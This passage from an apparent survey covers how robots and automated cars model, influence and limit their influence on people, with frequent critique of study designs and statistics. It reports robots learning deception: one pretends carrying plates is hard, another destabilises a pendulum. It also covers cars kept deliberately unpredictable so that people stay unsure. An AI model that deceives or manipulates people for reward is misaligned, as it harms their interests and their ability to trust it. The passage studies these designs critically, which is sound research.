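To plan for this kind of learning, a robot needs a model in which its behavior today affects how people will react later. In their 2025 framework, Sagheb and colleagues use two hidden variables. The strategy z, such as driving aggressively or defensively, can change from one moment or encounter to the next. The response rules φ determine how z changes, and they change slowly themselves:

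person's action = π(s, z)

next z = g_short(s, both agents' actions, z, φ)

next φ = g_long(s, both agents' actions, φ),

where s is the situation that everyone can see. A driver's rule may at first be to become defensive whenever the car merges ahead. After enough merges, it may be to speed up and close the gap. A static model leaves out the third line, so it keeps predicting the first reaction. The robot sees s but has to infer z and φ, so the planning problem is a MOMDP, as in the table-carrying task.

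One of Sagheb and colleagues' simulated drivers shows what the third line adds. This driver reacts to the car at first, but takes the lead if the car has merged ahead in more than three of the last six encounters. Suppose the car gains 5 points for merging if the driver gives way, loses 5 if the driver doesn't, and gains 2 for waiting. Suppose also that a driver who has taken the lead never gives way. A car with a static model tries to merge every time, so it gains 5 points in each of the first four encounters and loses 5 in each of the next 96, for a total of −460 over 100 encounters. A car that always waits scores 200. A car that alternates between merging and waiting never exceeds three merges in six encounters, so the driver keeps giving way and the car scores 350.

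In the researchers' simulation, these drivers also went back to reacting after a crash. A car that approximately solved the full MOMDP slowed them down more than the leader-follower car did, with fewer collisions and a higher reward. But its model already included both roles that the driver switched between, so the car only had to infer which role the driver was in and what would cause a switch. That is much easier than discovering how a real person changes.

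Sagheb and colleagues show that older methods follow from the same MOMDP once a designer simplifies it.

| Method | Strategy z | Response rules φ | When the robot expects to know the hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower planner | The robot's own plan, which the model lets the person see | Left out | Already knows them |
| Latent-strategy methods such as LILI and RILI | A hidden strategy that the robot estimates | Constant | At the next step |
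| One-step planner | The person's reward | The person's estimate of the robot's reward | Two steps ahead |
| Full framework | A hidden strategy | Change with the robot's behavior | Only as far as observations reveal them |

In the leader-follower case, the robot knows its own plan, so nothing remains hidden and the problem reduces to the nested optimization. Latent-strategy methods keep z hidden but use a single best estimate of it. Neither approach can represent a driver whose rules change in response to the car's repeated behavior. Modeling these changes makes the problem harder to solve, especially with several people, because the robot would need a separate z and φ for each person.

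Modeling how people adapt can also benefit them. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models how people's understanding of a robot arm changes as they learn to steer it. A beginner may expect the arm to respond instantly, then revise that expectation after seeing it lag behind the command. The researchers infer the rule for this adjustment from recordings of learners instead of assuming that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. The robot then chooses movements that should correct the person's mistakes sooner. In a study with a real arm, this helped participants learn to steer it better. Fading influence is desirable in this setting because the person can then do the task alone.

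### Keeping people unsure

In 2022, before they had the full framework, Sagheb and colleagues tried a more direct way to make influence last. They reasoned that people escape a car's influence when they learn to anticipate it, so a car that is harder to anticipate should keep its influence longer. They changed the leader-follower planner in three ways. One version added random noise to the car's actions, one rewarded the car for reaching unfamiliar situations, and one rewarded it for keeping people unsure of its aims. The reward in the last version was

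total reward = task reward + λ × H(b),

where H is entropy, λ is a weight, and b is what the person will believe about the robot at the next encounter. The belief concerns whether the robot cares about coordinating, for instance whether it wants to avoid a collision. The probing cars received a bonus for becoming less uncertain about the driver. This robot receives one for making the person more uncertain about the robot.

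The researchers tested the versions on five kinds of simulated driver, including two trained to imitate the in-person participants from the earlier experiment. The belief-entropy car slowed all five kinds significantly more than the original planner or the noisy one. However, the two imitations were trained on recordings of people reacting to the original planner, so they could not show how people would adapt to a car that behaved differently.

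The researchers then tried it with a flying drone and 11 people. Participants walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower, while the drone flew across their path. If a person insisted on going first, the drone had to back up. Each person crossed paths 25 times with a leader-follower drone, which always gave way at the same distance, and 25 times with the belief-entropy drone, which switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. The 2025 paper reports the same study and describes the belief-entropy drone's method as the one-step approximation listed in the table above.

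The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time backing up than the unpredictable drone (p < 0.001). Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the unpredictable drone kept its influence, but this is hard to judge because time spent backing up depends on when the drone gives way as well as on what the person does. A drone that sometimes waits until a person is very close may back up less even if people treat both drones alike. The statistics are also puzzling, since 11 people and 25 crossings give 275 pairs to compare, but the test has 327 degrees of freedom. The leader-follower drone backed up longer in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), so the study doesn't clearly show its influence fading.

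A later driving study is more convincing. Twenty college-age participants, 16 of them men, each completed 180 simulator trials, meeting each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the leader-follower planner, one added noise to that planner's actions, and one used a near-exact solution of the full framework. As before, all three were rewarded for slowing the participant down without crashing.

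All three cars influenced people at first. Participants then found ways to avoid the influence of the leader-follower and noisy cars, such as passing them. They made significantly less progress alongside the framework's car (p < 0.001 against each of the others, in both settings), and after 30 encounters it could still cross the intersection ahead of them. This is good evidence that planning for adaptation can make influence last longer, at least over 30 encounters in a simulator. As in the first experiment, being influenced lowered participants' scores.

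The framework's car had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection (p < 0.001). On the highway, it had about as many as the noisy car (p = 0.87). Sagheb and colleagues suggest that people wove between lanes to get past, which would have caused more crashes with every car. They say the lasting influence guides people toward defensive driving, but on the highway that driving was slower and not clearly safer.

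Participants found the framework's car harder to predict than the leader-follower car (p < 0.05) and the noisy car (p < 0.001), and felt that they had to change their own driving more. The car's reward had no entropy term to encourage unpredictability, so the unpredictability came from planning around what people would learn. Randomness alone did not stop people from adapting to the noisy car's overall plan, because small random changes in steering and speed left that plan easy to read.

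### Trading influence against trust

Mun and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind that study, have since argued that this kind of influence erodes too much trust. They designed their controller, BAIT, to balance influence and trust. It tracks the driver's belief φ about the car, which ranges from 0 (the car will insist on going first) to 1 (the car will give way). It also tracks how much weight the driver currently puts on progress and on safety. A driver who expects the car to give way tends to drive more aggressively.

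BAIT scores each possible plan partly by the belief it would produce:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)².

H is the entropy of the driver's belief, and β sets the balance. The influence cost is low when the driver can't tell what the automated car will do, and slightly lower still if the car seems assertive. The trust cost is low when the driver is sure what the car will do, and slightly lower still if it seems accommodating. These costs apply only during a negotiation, when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the automated car is ahead.

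| How sure the driver is that the car will give way | Entropy, bits | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

A controller that minimizes the influence cost therefore tries to keep the driver close to 50/50 on whether the car will give way. One that minimizes the trust cost makes it clear that the car will give way. The adaptive version chooses between the two costs at each encounter. It uses the influence cost if fewer than 60 percent of its last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and the trust cost otherwise.

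A separate limit applies to the cost of the task itself, which covers collisions and failed merges. The planner in effect rejects any plan for which

average predicted cost + standard deviation > 2.5.

For example, a plan with an average cost of 1.5 passes if the standard deviation is 0.8 but fails if it is 1.2. Mun and colleagues call this a conditional value-at-risk constraint, but that term normally refers to the average cost across the worst outcomes. Adding one standard deviation to the mean is a cruder check. It also covers only the costs the model predicts, so a plan can pass and still be dangerous if the driver brakes later than expected.

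Simulated drivers made significantly less progress alongside the influence version than alongside the trust version, with the adaptive version in between. But Mun and colleagues had programmed these drivers to become cautious when the entropy of their belief was above 0.75, and aggressive when it stayed below 0.70 for six steps, so a controller that raises entropy was bound to do well with them. The simulation shows that BAIT can find and use such a rule, but it doesn't show whether people follow it.

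The user study is better evidence. Thirty people drove in the simulator and met each version 20 times in a row. They rated from one to seven how much they agreed with statements such as "I trusted this AV to behave safely during our interactions."

| Version | Trust, median | Comfort, median | Discomfort, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |

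Participants got farthest with the trust version, and got even farther as they learned that it would let them through. They got significantly less far with the adaptive version (p < 0.01), a distance not detectably different from that with the influence version (p = 0.811). They trusted the adaptive version more than the influence version (p = 0.0128), so adapting seems to have recovered some trust without giving up much influence.

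The adaptive version's median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and participants were about as uneasy with it as with the influence version. They also found it harder to anticipate than the trust version, with a median of 4 compared with 6. Switching between modes may be part of the reason, since a car that is sometimes accommodating and sometimes assertive gives people two patterns to learn. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive version sacrifices comfort and plan to make the switching smoother.

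They also ran the adaptive version on a Polaris GEM, a small electric vehicle, which tried to merge in front of a second GEM with a human driver. It completed the merge in all ten encounters, and the driver consistently yielded. This shows that the method, which took about 0.11 seconds per step in simulation, runs fast enough for a real vehicle. But with ten encounters and no other controller for comparison, the test can't establish whether the unpredictability made the driver yield.

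### Whether the robot has to be unpredictable

These robots vary their own behavior so that people keep responding predictably. Drivers yield at every encounter, as the planner wants, because they can never be sure what would happen if they didn't. Their uncertainty undermines the leader-follower game's assumption that the driver knows the car's plan and picks the best reply. The belief-entropy robots still use that game to predict people's reactions, even though their reward includes a bonus for keeping people in doubt.

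So much doubt may not be necessary. Suppose a human driver faces the same payoffs as the car in the earlier merge example, with 5 points for holding speed if the car gives way, −100 if it doesn't, and 2 for braking. Holding speed is worthwhile only if the driver is more than about 97 percent sure that the car will give way. At that point, the entropy of the driver's belief is about 0.19 bits. This driver would brake once the entropy rose above that level, but the belief-entropy bonus keeps growing until the entropy is 1 bit, more than five times as much.

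A driver who is certain that the car won't give way would brake too, even though there is no entropy. Mun and colleagues simulated a controller that was both predictable and assertive. Drivers got as far alongside it as alongside the trust version, which scored 1,958 on their measure of progress, compared with 1,534 for the influence version. They conclude that predictability matters more for influence than whether the driver expects the car to yield. But this result follows from a rule in the simulation, which made drivers aggressive whenever they had been sure about the car for long enough, even if they were sure it would not yield. A person in that position would be driving into a car that they expected to hold its course. The user study did not include a predictable, assertive car.

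Cooper and colleagues' experiment suggests the opposite. Their car followed a simple rule about when to stand firm, and it relied on people predicting its behavior, because a threat deters only those who know what will happen. Many of the people who bullied the car stopped after a single punishment, and 85 percent of the group described its driving as fair. The car was defending a right of way that people recognized, whereas Sagheb and colleagues' cars were slowing people down to earn points. People may more readily accept a robot that predictably limits what they can take from it than one that tries to take something from them.

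Mun and colleagues mention that a robot can also influence people openly, through what it signals to them, but they object that the existing method assumes people don't change over time. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated cars should vary their behavior a little so that drivers can't systematically exploit them. On a public road, this would make the car harder to predict for drivers who cut in, but also for a cyclist behind it or a pedestrian at the next crossing, neither of whom was trying to exploit it.

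## How designers limit a robot's influence

BAIT limits its influence with a penalty for lost trust and a cap on the predicted cost of each plan. Other designs set limits through the robot's objective, the moves it is allowed to make, or what people know about it. Each kind of limit can fail to prevent some harms. For example, a car can mislead a driver without delaying them, or take the driver's turn after openly signaling that it will.

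### A cost for making someone worse off

A car that treats other drivers as obstacles stays out of their way even if its objective is selfish. Once it can predict their reactions, the same objective leads it to cut them off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, therefore add a *courtesy term* to the merging planner's objective, which measures how much worse off the other driver is than in some reference case:

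courtesy cost = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in the reference case)

total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost.

A cost here is a reward with the sign reversed, and λ is the weight given to courtesy. The car incurs a cost for making the driver worse off than the reference but gets no reward for making them better off. Sun and colleagues base this asymmetry on evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

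A large enough λ can reverse the car's decision to merge in the earlier example. Suppose the driver will certainly brake, so the car gains 5 points by cutting in closely, 4 by merging with more room, and 2 by waiting. The driver loses 1.5 points if the car cuts in closely and 0.5 if it leaves more room.

| What the car does | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 2 | Total if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in closely | 5 | 2 | −2.5 |
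| Merges with more room | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Waits | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The car cuts in closely if λ is below 1, leaves more room if it is between 1 and 4, and waits if it is above 4. In much the same way, Sun and colleagues' simulated car left a larger gap as λ rose, and the driver behind braked less. When that driver started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead of in front.

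The result also depends on the reference case. Sun and colleagues tried three:

- the automated car isn't there
- it does whatever helps the driver most
- it carries on as before, for instance at the same speed.

The three references lead to the same behavior when the human driver wants to keep going straight. They differ when the driver wants to turn right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. If the reference is that the car carries on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car goes first at no added courtesy cost. Under either of the other references, the driver would have turned immediately, so the car slows down to let them in. By choosing a reference, the designer in effect decides who is entitled to go first.

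Courtesy to one driver can also delay another. In one simulation, an automated car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, with a third car behind it. When the courtesy weight λ was high enough, the automated car backed up to block the third car until the oncoming driver had passed. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so the third car's delay did not affect the automated car's plan.

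Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term. They used inverse reinforcement learning on 100 recorded lane changes from a California highway to learn one reward function with the term and one without it, then used each to plan 53 other lane changes. The plans with courtesy were closer to what the drivers had done and left larger gaps for the driver behind. These 53 lane changes were not in the training data, so the improvement isn't just the better fit that any extra term would give. But it doesn't show that the drivers were considerate, since leaving room for the car behind also protects a driver from being hit.

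Sun and colleagues' planner has to know the other driver's objective function. It also looked only one second ahead, so it ignored any inconvenience to that driver after that. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that λ, the weight on courtesy, is hard to set. Recordings of human drivers can be used to measure how courteous people are, but not to decide how courteous an automated car should be.

### Counting the other driver's reward

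A designer can also give the other driver's reward a weight of its own. *Social value orientation*, a measure from psychology, describes how much someone values other people's outcomes relative to their own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) expresses it as an angle φ:

total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward.

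Social value orientation is an angle that describes how an agent weighs its own reward against another person's. At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. Schwarting and colleagues brought this angle into automated driving in 2019. According to *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023), they estimated each human driver's angle to predict what the driver would do, and checked the method on merges and left turns across traffic. The angle was therefore part of their model of how humans respond. It limits the automated car's influence only when a designer also puts it in the car's own objective.

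If the car's actions can only hurt the other driver, the angle φ works like a courtesy weight of λ = tan φ, so 45° corresponds to λ = 1. The two methods differ when the car could help the other driver. Suppose the car would lose 1 point by slowing down, and a driver waiting to pull out would gain 2, compared with the car carrying on. If carrying on is the reference, a courteous car never slows down, however large λ is. A car with a social weight slows down if φ is above about 27°.

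*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes weighing only the vehicle's own reward, or only other drivers' rewards, as worse for traffic than some mix of the two. It can also be hard to decide whose reward an outcome belongs to. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it doesn't fit neatly into either driver's reward.

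A social weight may even increase a car's incentive to influence people. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), the automated cars have such a weight and are meant to influence human drivers so that the group does better. For example, a car that adds up everyone's rewards may brake in front of one driver, who loses 4 points, because five others gain 1 point each.

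### Planning a merge for both cars

*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* tested a weight of this kind with people. An automated car and a human driver start side by side, and each has to move into the other's lane before the road ends. The planner looks for the pair of plans that maximizes

α × car's reward + (1 − α) × driver's reward,

where α is the *selfishness factor*. The car carries out the first step of its own plan and treats the other plan as a prediction of what the driver will do. In the 2016 planner, the modeled driver looks after only their own reward. Here, the modeled driver goes along with whatever is best for the weighted pair.

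Twenty-one people took part, steering with a keyboard while viewing the road from above. The researchers didn't tell them that the other car was automated. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its lane in time.

| Selfishness factor α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Automated car failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

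People also merged significantly faster when α was 0.6 than when it was 1 (p < 0.05), and the automated car did at least as well. Being considerate therefore does not seem to have hurt the car's performance. However, there were only about 54 trials for each value of α, so the gap between 4.3 and 8.3 percent is about two failures.

Changing α also changes how the planner predicts the person will act. At α = 1, it expects the person to work entirely for the automated car's goal. That expectation is false, and the researchers think this is probably why the selfish car did worse. So the study can't separate the benefit of a fairer objective from that of a more realistic prediction.

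People rated the completely unselfish car the least considerate of all, although its objective included only their reward. It had no lane preference of its own, so it often steered at random even after the person had finished merging. The researchers suggest that people have to see a driver as rational before they will call the driver considerate.

### Returning to caution when the model fails

In all of these methods, a large enough gain for the car can outweigh a loss for someone else. A safety constraint, by contrast, rules out a move no matter how much reward it would bring.

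Some automated cars have a *safety monitor*, which takes control from the planner when a collision is close to becoming unavoidable. The monitor works out in advance which situations are unsafe, meaning that the car could not be sure of avoiding a crash if the other driver did the worst thing possible. Because the worst case includes the other driver swerving straight at the car, the monitor interrupts many ordinary merges. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) makes the monitor less cautious by having it ignore maneuvers to which a leader-follower model assigns a probability of 0.001 or less.

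The model of the driver might be wrong, so the monitor also tracks how well it fits the driver's behavior. The monitor scales the driver's rewards by a number β, as in Fisac and colleagues' highway test. It assigns a probability to each of three possible values of β (20, 1 and 0.1), where 0.1 means a nearly random driver. It also infers whether the driver is leading or following.

Suppose the monitor assigns a 99.9 percent probability to β being 20 and splits the rest evenly between 1 and 0.1. Braking is worth 4 points more to the driver than holding speed. The monitor calculates about a 0.02 percent chance that the driver will hold speed, so it doesn't guard against this. If the driver holds speed anyway, the probability that β is 0.1 rises to 96 percent under Bayes' rule. The chance that the driver will hold speed again is now 38 percent, so the monitor guards against it.

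Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated encounters with each kind of driver in each setting. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner.

| Setting and simulated driver | Full caution | Adjustable caution |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, follows the model | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| Roundabout, follows it with errors | 29.8% | 7.3% |
| Roundabout, ignores the other car | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Highway, follows the model | 28.3% | 9.2% |
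| Highway, follows it with errors | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| Highway, ignores the other car | 64.8% | 62.3% |

There were no collisions in any of these conditions. When the researchers removed the check on how well the model fit, the car collided with 25 percent of the drivers who ignored it at the roundabout. This is good evidence for the check, although 20 encounters per condition are too few to rule out occasional crashes. However, the monitor can detect that its model is wrong only after the driver has done something unexpected. By then, the car may be in a position that seemed safe only because the monitor had not accounted for that behavior.

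The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adjustable monitor flagged fewer as unsafe than the fully cautious one, but it still flagged some, so people accept situations that it would interrupt.

The monitor doesn't discourage influence. It leaves the planner more freedom to merge in front of a driver who usually gives way, regardless of whether the driver minds.

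### Influence only where there is a way out

Before trying to influence someone, a robot can also check that it could still avoid a collision if the attempt failed. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) applies this check to a person and a robot arm at the same table, where neither knows which object the other is reaching for.

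In a *reach-avoid game*, the robot tries to reach a target, such as a bottle, without ever entering a failure state, such as a collision with the person's arm. The other player tries to stop it. A position is winning if the robot can reach the target safely whatever the other player does. To find the winning positions, a solver can start at the target and work backward, adding each safe position from which the robot has a move that keeps it winning against every reply. In symbols, the value of a position x is

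V(x) = max{g(x), min{l(x), V(next position)}},

where the robot makes the move that is best for it and the person makes the reply that is worst for the robot. The function g is above zero in a failure state, and l is zero or below at the target. The robot wins from x if V(x) is zero or below.

If the robot had to guard against anything the person might do, it would often have to keep its distance until they had finished. SLIDE, a method from Pandya and colleagues, therefore treats the interaction as a game in which the person can respond only in ways that a neural network predicts are plausible given the robot's plan. The game's state includes the robot's belief about the person, so the solver can account for how that belief will change.

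In an invented example, a robot is deciding whether to reach for a bottle that a person also wants. If it does, the network predicts a 95 percent chance that the person will switch to a mug and a 5 percent chance that they will keep going. If the designer's cutoff is 1 percent, the robot must plan for both responses, so it may reach for the bottle only if it could still finish safely when the person keeps going, perhaps by taking another object. If the cutoff is 10 percent, the robot ignores the chance that the person keeps going, and may have no safe way to finish if they do.

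Pandya and colleagues compared SLIDE with other methods, running 1,000 simulated trials of each. The simulated person and the robot preferred different types of object, and the person would switch if both seemed to be going for the same type.

| Method | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Reach-avoid, person could do anything | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
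| Reach-avoid, prediction ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 24 percent faster than the same method without a prediction of influence, and it collided in five more trials per 1,000 than the most cautious method. Even the most cautious method had some collisions because the researchers used neural networks to approximate the solution, as an exact one would have been impractical. They suggest checking the approximate solution afterwards for stronger assurance.

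The simulated people in these trials behaved as the network had been trained to predict. When the person instead stubbornly never switched, the collision rate was 1.8 percent, and in one example SLIDE stopped trying to influence the person after a few time steps and took another object. When the person always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be targeting, the rate roughly doubled to 3.8 percent because the network didn't predict those responses.

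SLIDE's limit protects the person from being hit, but not from losing the object they wanted. In one trial, the simulated person switched from a bottle to a mug after 1.2 seconds. In the results, this appears only as a faster finish for the robot.

### A cap on the chance of getting too close

He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, apply a safety limit to a car that is trying to cross an intersection first. Its planner predicts that the human driver will switch from leading to following if the car behaves enough like a leader. The cars must stay at least 7.5 metres apart, which is one and a half car lengths, and the planner accepts a plan only if

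P(the cars stay that far apart for the whole plan) ≥ 0.98.

He and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each case. These are the results when the human driver initially intended to go first:

| Driver's chance of switching, as the planner assumes | Driver's actual chance | Automated car crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 78.1% |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 78.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0% |

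A car that used the leader-follower model without planning to persuade these drivers never crossed first against them. The sudden drop in the last row comes from the safety limit. If the planner estimates a 5 percent chance that the driver won't switch, trying to go first breaks the 2 percent limit, so the car gives way.

However, the limit applies to the planner's predictions, which may be wrong. In the second row, the planner assigns a 100 percent chance to the driver switching, so it calculates no risk in going first. The actual chance is only 30 percent each time the driver reconsiders. The car still usually went first, perhaps because the driver had several chances to switch. With a 30 percent chance each time, the probability of switching within five chances is 83 percent.

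None of the runs had a collision, but this doesn't show that the 2 percent limit was responsible, because both cars were replanning and had reasons to avoid a crash. He and his colleagues have not yet tested the planner with people. Their limit also doesn't specify who should go first. The simulated drivers who switched gave up a turn they would otherwise have taken.

### Robots that exploit trust

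None of these limits considers what a person believes about the robot. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give the example of a robot and a person setting a table. Each can carry up to two plates at a time, over two rounds, and they can't both carry plates in the same round. Their rewards are

robot's reward = plates on the table − 0.2 × (plates carried)², summed over the rounds

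person's reward = plates on the table − 0.25 × (plates carried)², summed over the rounds.

The person doesn't know how much effort the robot needs to carry plates. A *trusting* person assumes the robot isn't trying to influence them, so if it brings only one plate, they conclude that carrying two is hard for it.

| What the robot assumes | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
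|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows its effort cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| The person is trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

When the robot pretends that carrying plates is hard, it gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot found this trick by maximizing its reward with a model of how people interpret its behavior, without anyone programming it to deceive. A person who suspected a trick would be harder to fool if they already thought carrying plates took the robot little effort, but the trick could still work if they had no idea how much effort it took.

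If the reference is the honest case, a courtesy term with λ above 0.2 would stop this robot from misleading the person, because misleading is then worth 2.8 − 2λ, which is less than 2.4. But deception doesn't always leave people worse off. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table toward a goal, and the robot at first pulled it the wrong way to convince the person that it didn't care about the goal. The person took over, and both scored better on their objectives than when the robot always pushed toward the goal. A courtesy term would not penalize that deception.

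Losey and Sadigh tested this kind of behavior with ten people who balanced a pendulum on a computer screen with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other first unbalanced the pendulum to get the person more involved. People did more of the balancing with the second version (p < .001), but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time (p < .05).

Both versions of the robot were supposed to keep the pendulum upright. People rated how far they believed this on a seven-point scale, giving the helpful robot an average of 5.60 and the other 3.45. Yet they felt they understood the two about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = 0.38). They were misled without noticing, so asking people whether they understand a robot may not reveal that it is deceiving them. Losey and Sadigh see a possible use for such deception in physical rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much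 can keep patients from making an effort.

### Announcing a signal in advance

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, write that relying on unpredictability to keep people unsure can be criticized as "a form of strategic dishonesty." They propose that an autonomous car commit publicly to a rule for when it will signal.

One method comes from *Bayesian persuasion*, an economic theory about how a sender can influence someone who knows exactly how it chooses its signals. In one example, an automated car and a human driver reach an intersection together. The car already knows whether it will go or stop, and it can nudge forward as a signal. The driver thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the car will go.

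| Driver's choice | Driver's reward if the car goes | Driver's reward if the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Drive recklessly | −3 | 1 |
| Drive only if clear | 0 | −1 |

If p is the driver's estimate of the chance that the car will go, being careful is at least as good as being reckless when

−(1 − p) ≥ (1 − p) − 3p,

which means that p is at least 0.4. At 20 percent, the driver is reckless, so the car has to raise the estimate.

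People may not fully believe a signal, so Peng and colleagues include a trust level θ between 0 and 1:

driver's new estimate = (1 − θ) × original estimate + θ × estimate by Bayes' rule.

The most convincing possible signal would raise the Bayes' rule estimate to 1, which would make the driver's new estimate 0.2 + 0.8θ. This reaches 0.4 only if θ is at least 0.25. No signal can persuade a driver with less trust than that, so the car falls back on a cautious rule such as always yielding.

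For more trusting drivers, the car always nudges when it will go, but it also nudges before some stops, as often as it can while keeping the signal just convincing enough. At θ = 0.6, it nudges before about 22 percent of its stops. Overall, it nudges about 37.5 percent of the time, and nearly half of those nudges come before a stop.

Under the payoffs in the table, a driver averages 0.2 points with no signal and 0.45 with this rule, but would average 0.8 with a fully informative rule, where the car nudged only when it was going to go. The designers accept this 0.35-point shortfall because the car's objective rewards careful driving even when the car is about to stop.

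Peng and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic with eight automated cars and eight human drivers whose trust level was 0.6.

| Automated car's method | Collisions per crossing | Drivers who were careful |
|---|---|---|
| Never signals | 0 | 0% |
| Signals as if drivers trusted it completely | 0.203 | 0% |
| Signals with the correct trust level | 0 | 38.0% |

With the wrong trust level, the nudge was 1.45 units long instead of the 1.64 needed. Drivers ignored the nudge, but the car assumed it had worked and drove into the intersection, which led to collisions. A car that checked whether the driver was yielding could have avoided many of them. The car that never signaled always yielded, so it had no collisions but caused congestion. The results show that the trust level matters to this planner, but they don't show that persuasion is safer than yielding. Peng and colleagues say their method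 also improves traffic flow, but they report no figures for this.

A public rule is transparent only to people who know about it. The simulated drivers knew the car's signaling policy, but a real driver probably wouldn't have read it. Peng and colleagues partly address this by choosing a nudge that should be equally convincing to someone who judges it by intuition. They have not tested whether people interpret it that way.

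### Which harms the limits prevent

A robot's influence can harm people by causing a collision, delaying them, or taking away their choice of how to act. The studies measured some of these harms much more than others.

| Limit | Collision | The other person's lost time | The person's say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy term | Gap left for the driver behind | Predicted cost to a simulated driver | Not measured |
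| Merging planned for both cars | Participants' ratings of safety | Participants' merge times and missed lanes | Participants' ratings of consideration |
| Monitor with adjustable caution | Simulated collisions | Not measured | Not measured |
| SLIDE | Simulated collisions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Persuasive trajectories | Simulated collisions | Who crossed first | Not measured |
| Trust-aware persuasion | Simulated collisions | How often simulated drivers were careful | Not measured |

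The strictest limits are on collisions, but the researchers counted collisions only with simulated people, whose behavior mostly resembled the planner's predictions. The merging study is the only one in the table that measured real people's time. It also came closest to measuring how much say they had, but someone can find a car considerate and still have had no choice about what to do. People keep part of that choice in Tung and colleagues' workspaces, where they can still pick any goal.

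A designer could combine these limits. A courtesy term would discourage a car that influences other drivers from delaying them for a small gain, and a reach-avoid constraint would make it keep an escape maneuver available. Neither would require the car to tell drivers what it was doing or let them refuse.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this third harm for AI systems in general, mainly recommender systems and chatbots. It assesses possible manipulation by whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts on that incentive systematically, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether the influence harms them. One of its examples is a recommender system that benefits from making its users more predictable. A stability reward gives a robot the same incentive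 directly, as part of its objective.

Awareness is particularly important in their account. Influence is persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, coercion if they know but don't agree, and may be manipulation if they don't know. By these definitions, a car that edges toward a gap and waits to see whether another driver makes room is persuading. A car that cuts in so closely that the other driver can only brake or crash is closer to coercion. The robot that unbalanced the pendulum comes closest to manipulation, even if the extra practice was good for people.

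Some researchers would go further and treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system that deals with people will influence them, and that some are useful only because they do. A tutoring program that chooses the order of math exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe. Influence can be useful on the road too. Designers can remove a system's incentive to influence people by having it plan as if its actions had no effect on them, but the obstacle-avoiding cars plan this way and can get stuck at four-way stops. A stuck car also influences people, because it delays everyone behind it.

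Designers can't avoid influence altogether, but that doesn't justify any particular kind. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and Carroll and colleagues find that choosing this baseline involves value judgments, much as choosing a reference case does for a courteous car. They suggest asking people how they would like a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. A robot that hands someone a mug every day could ask these questions, but a car that meets a driver for three seconds can't, so its designers would have to rely on rules that both sides already accept, such as who has the right of way.
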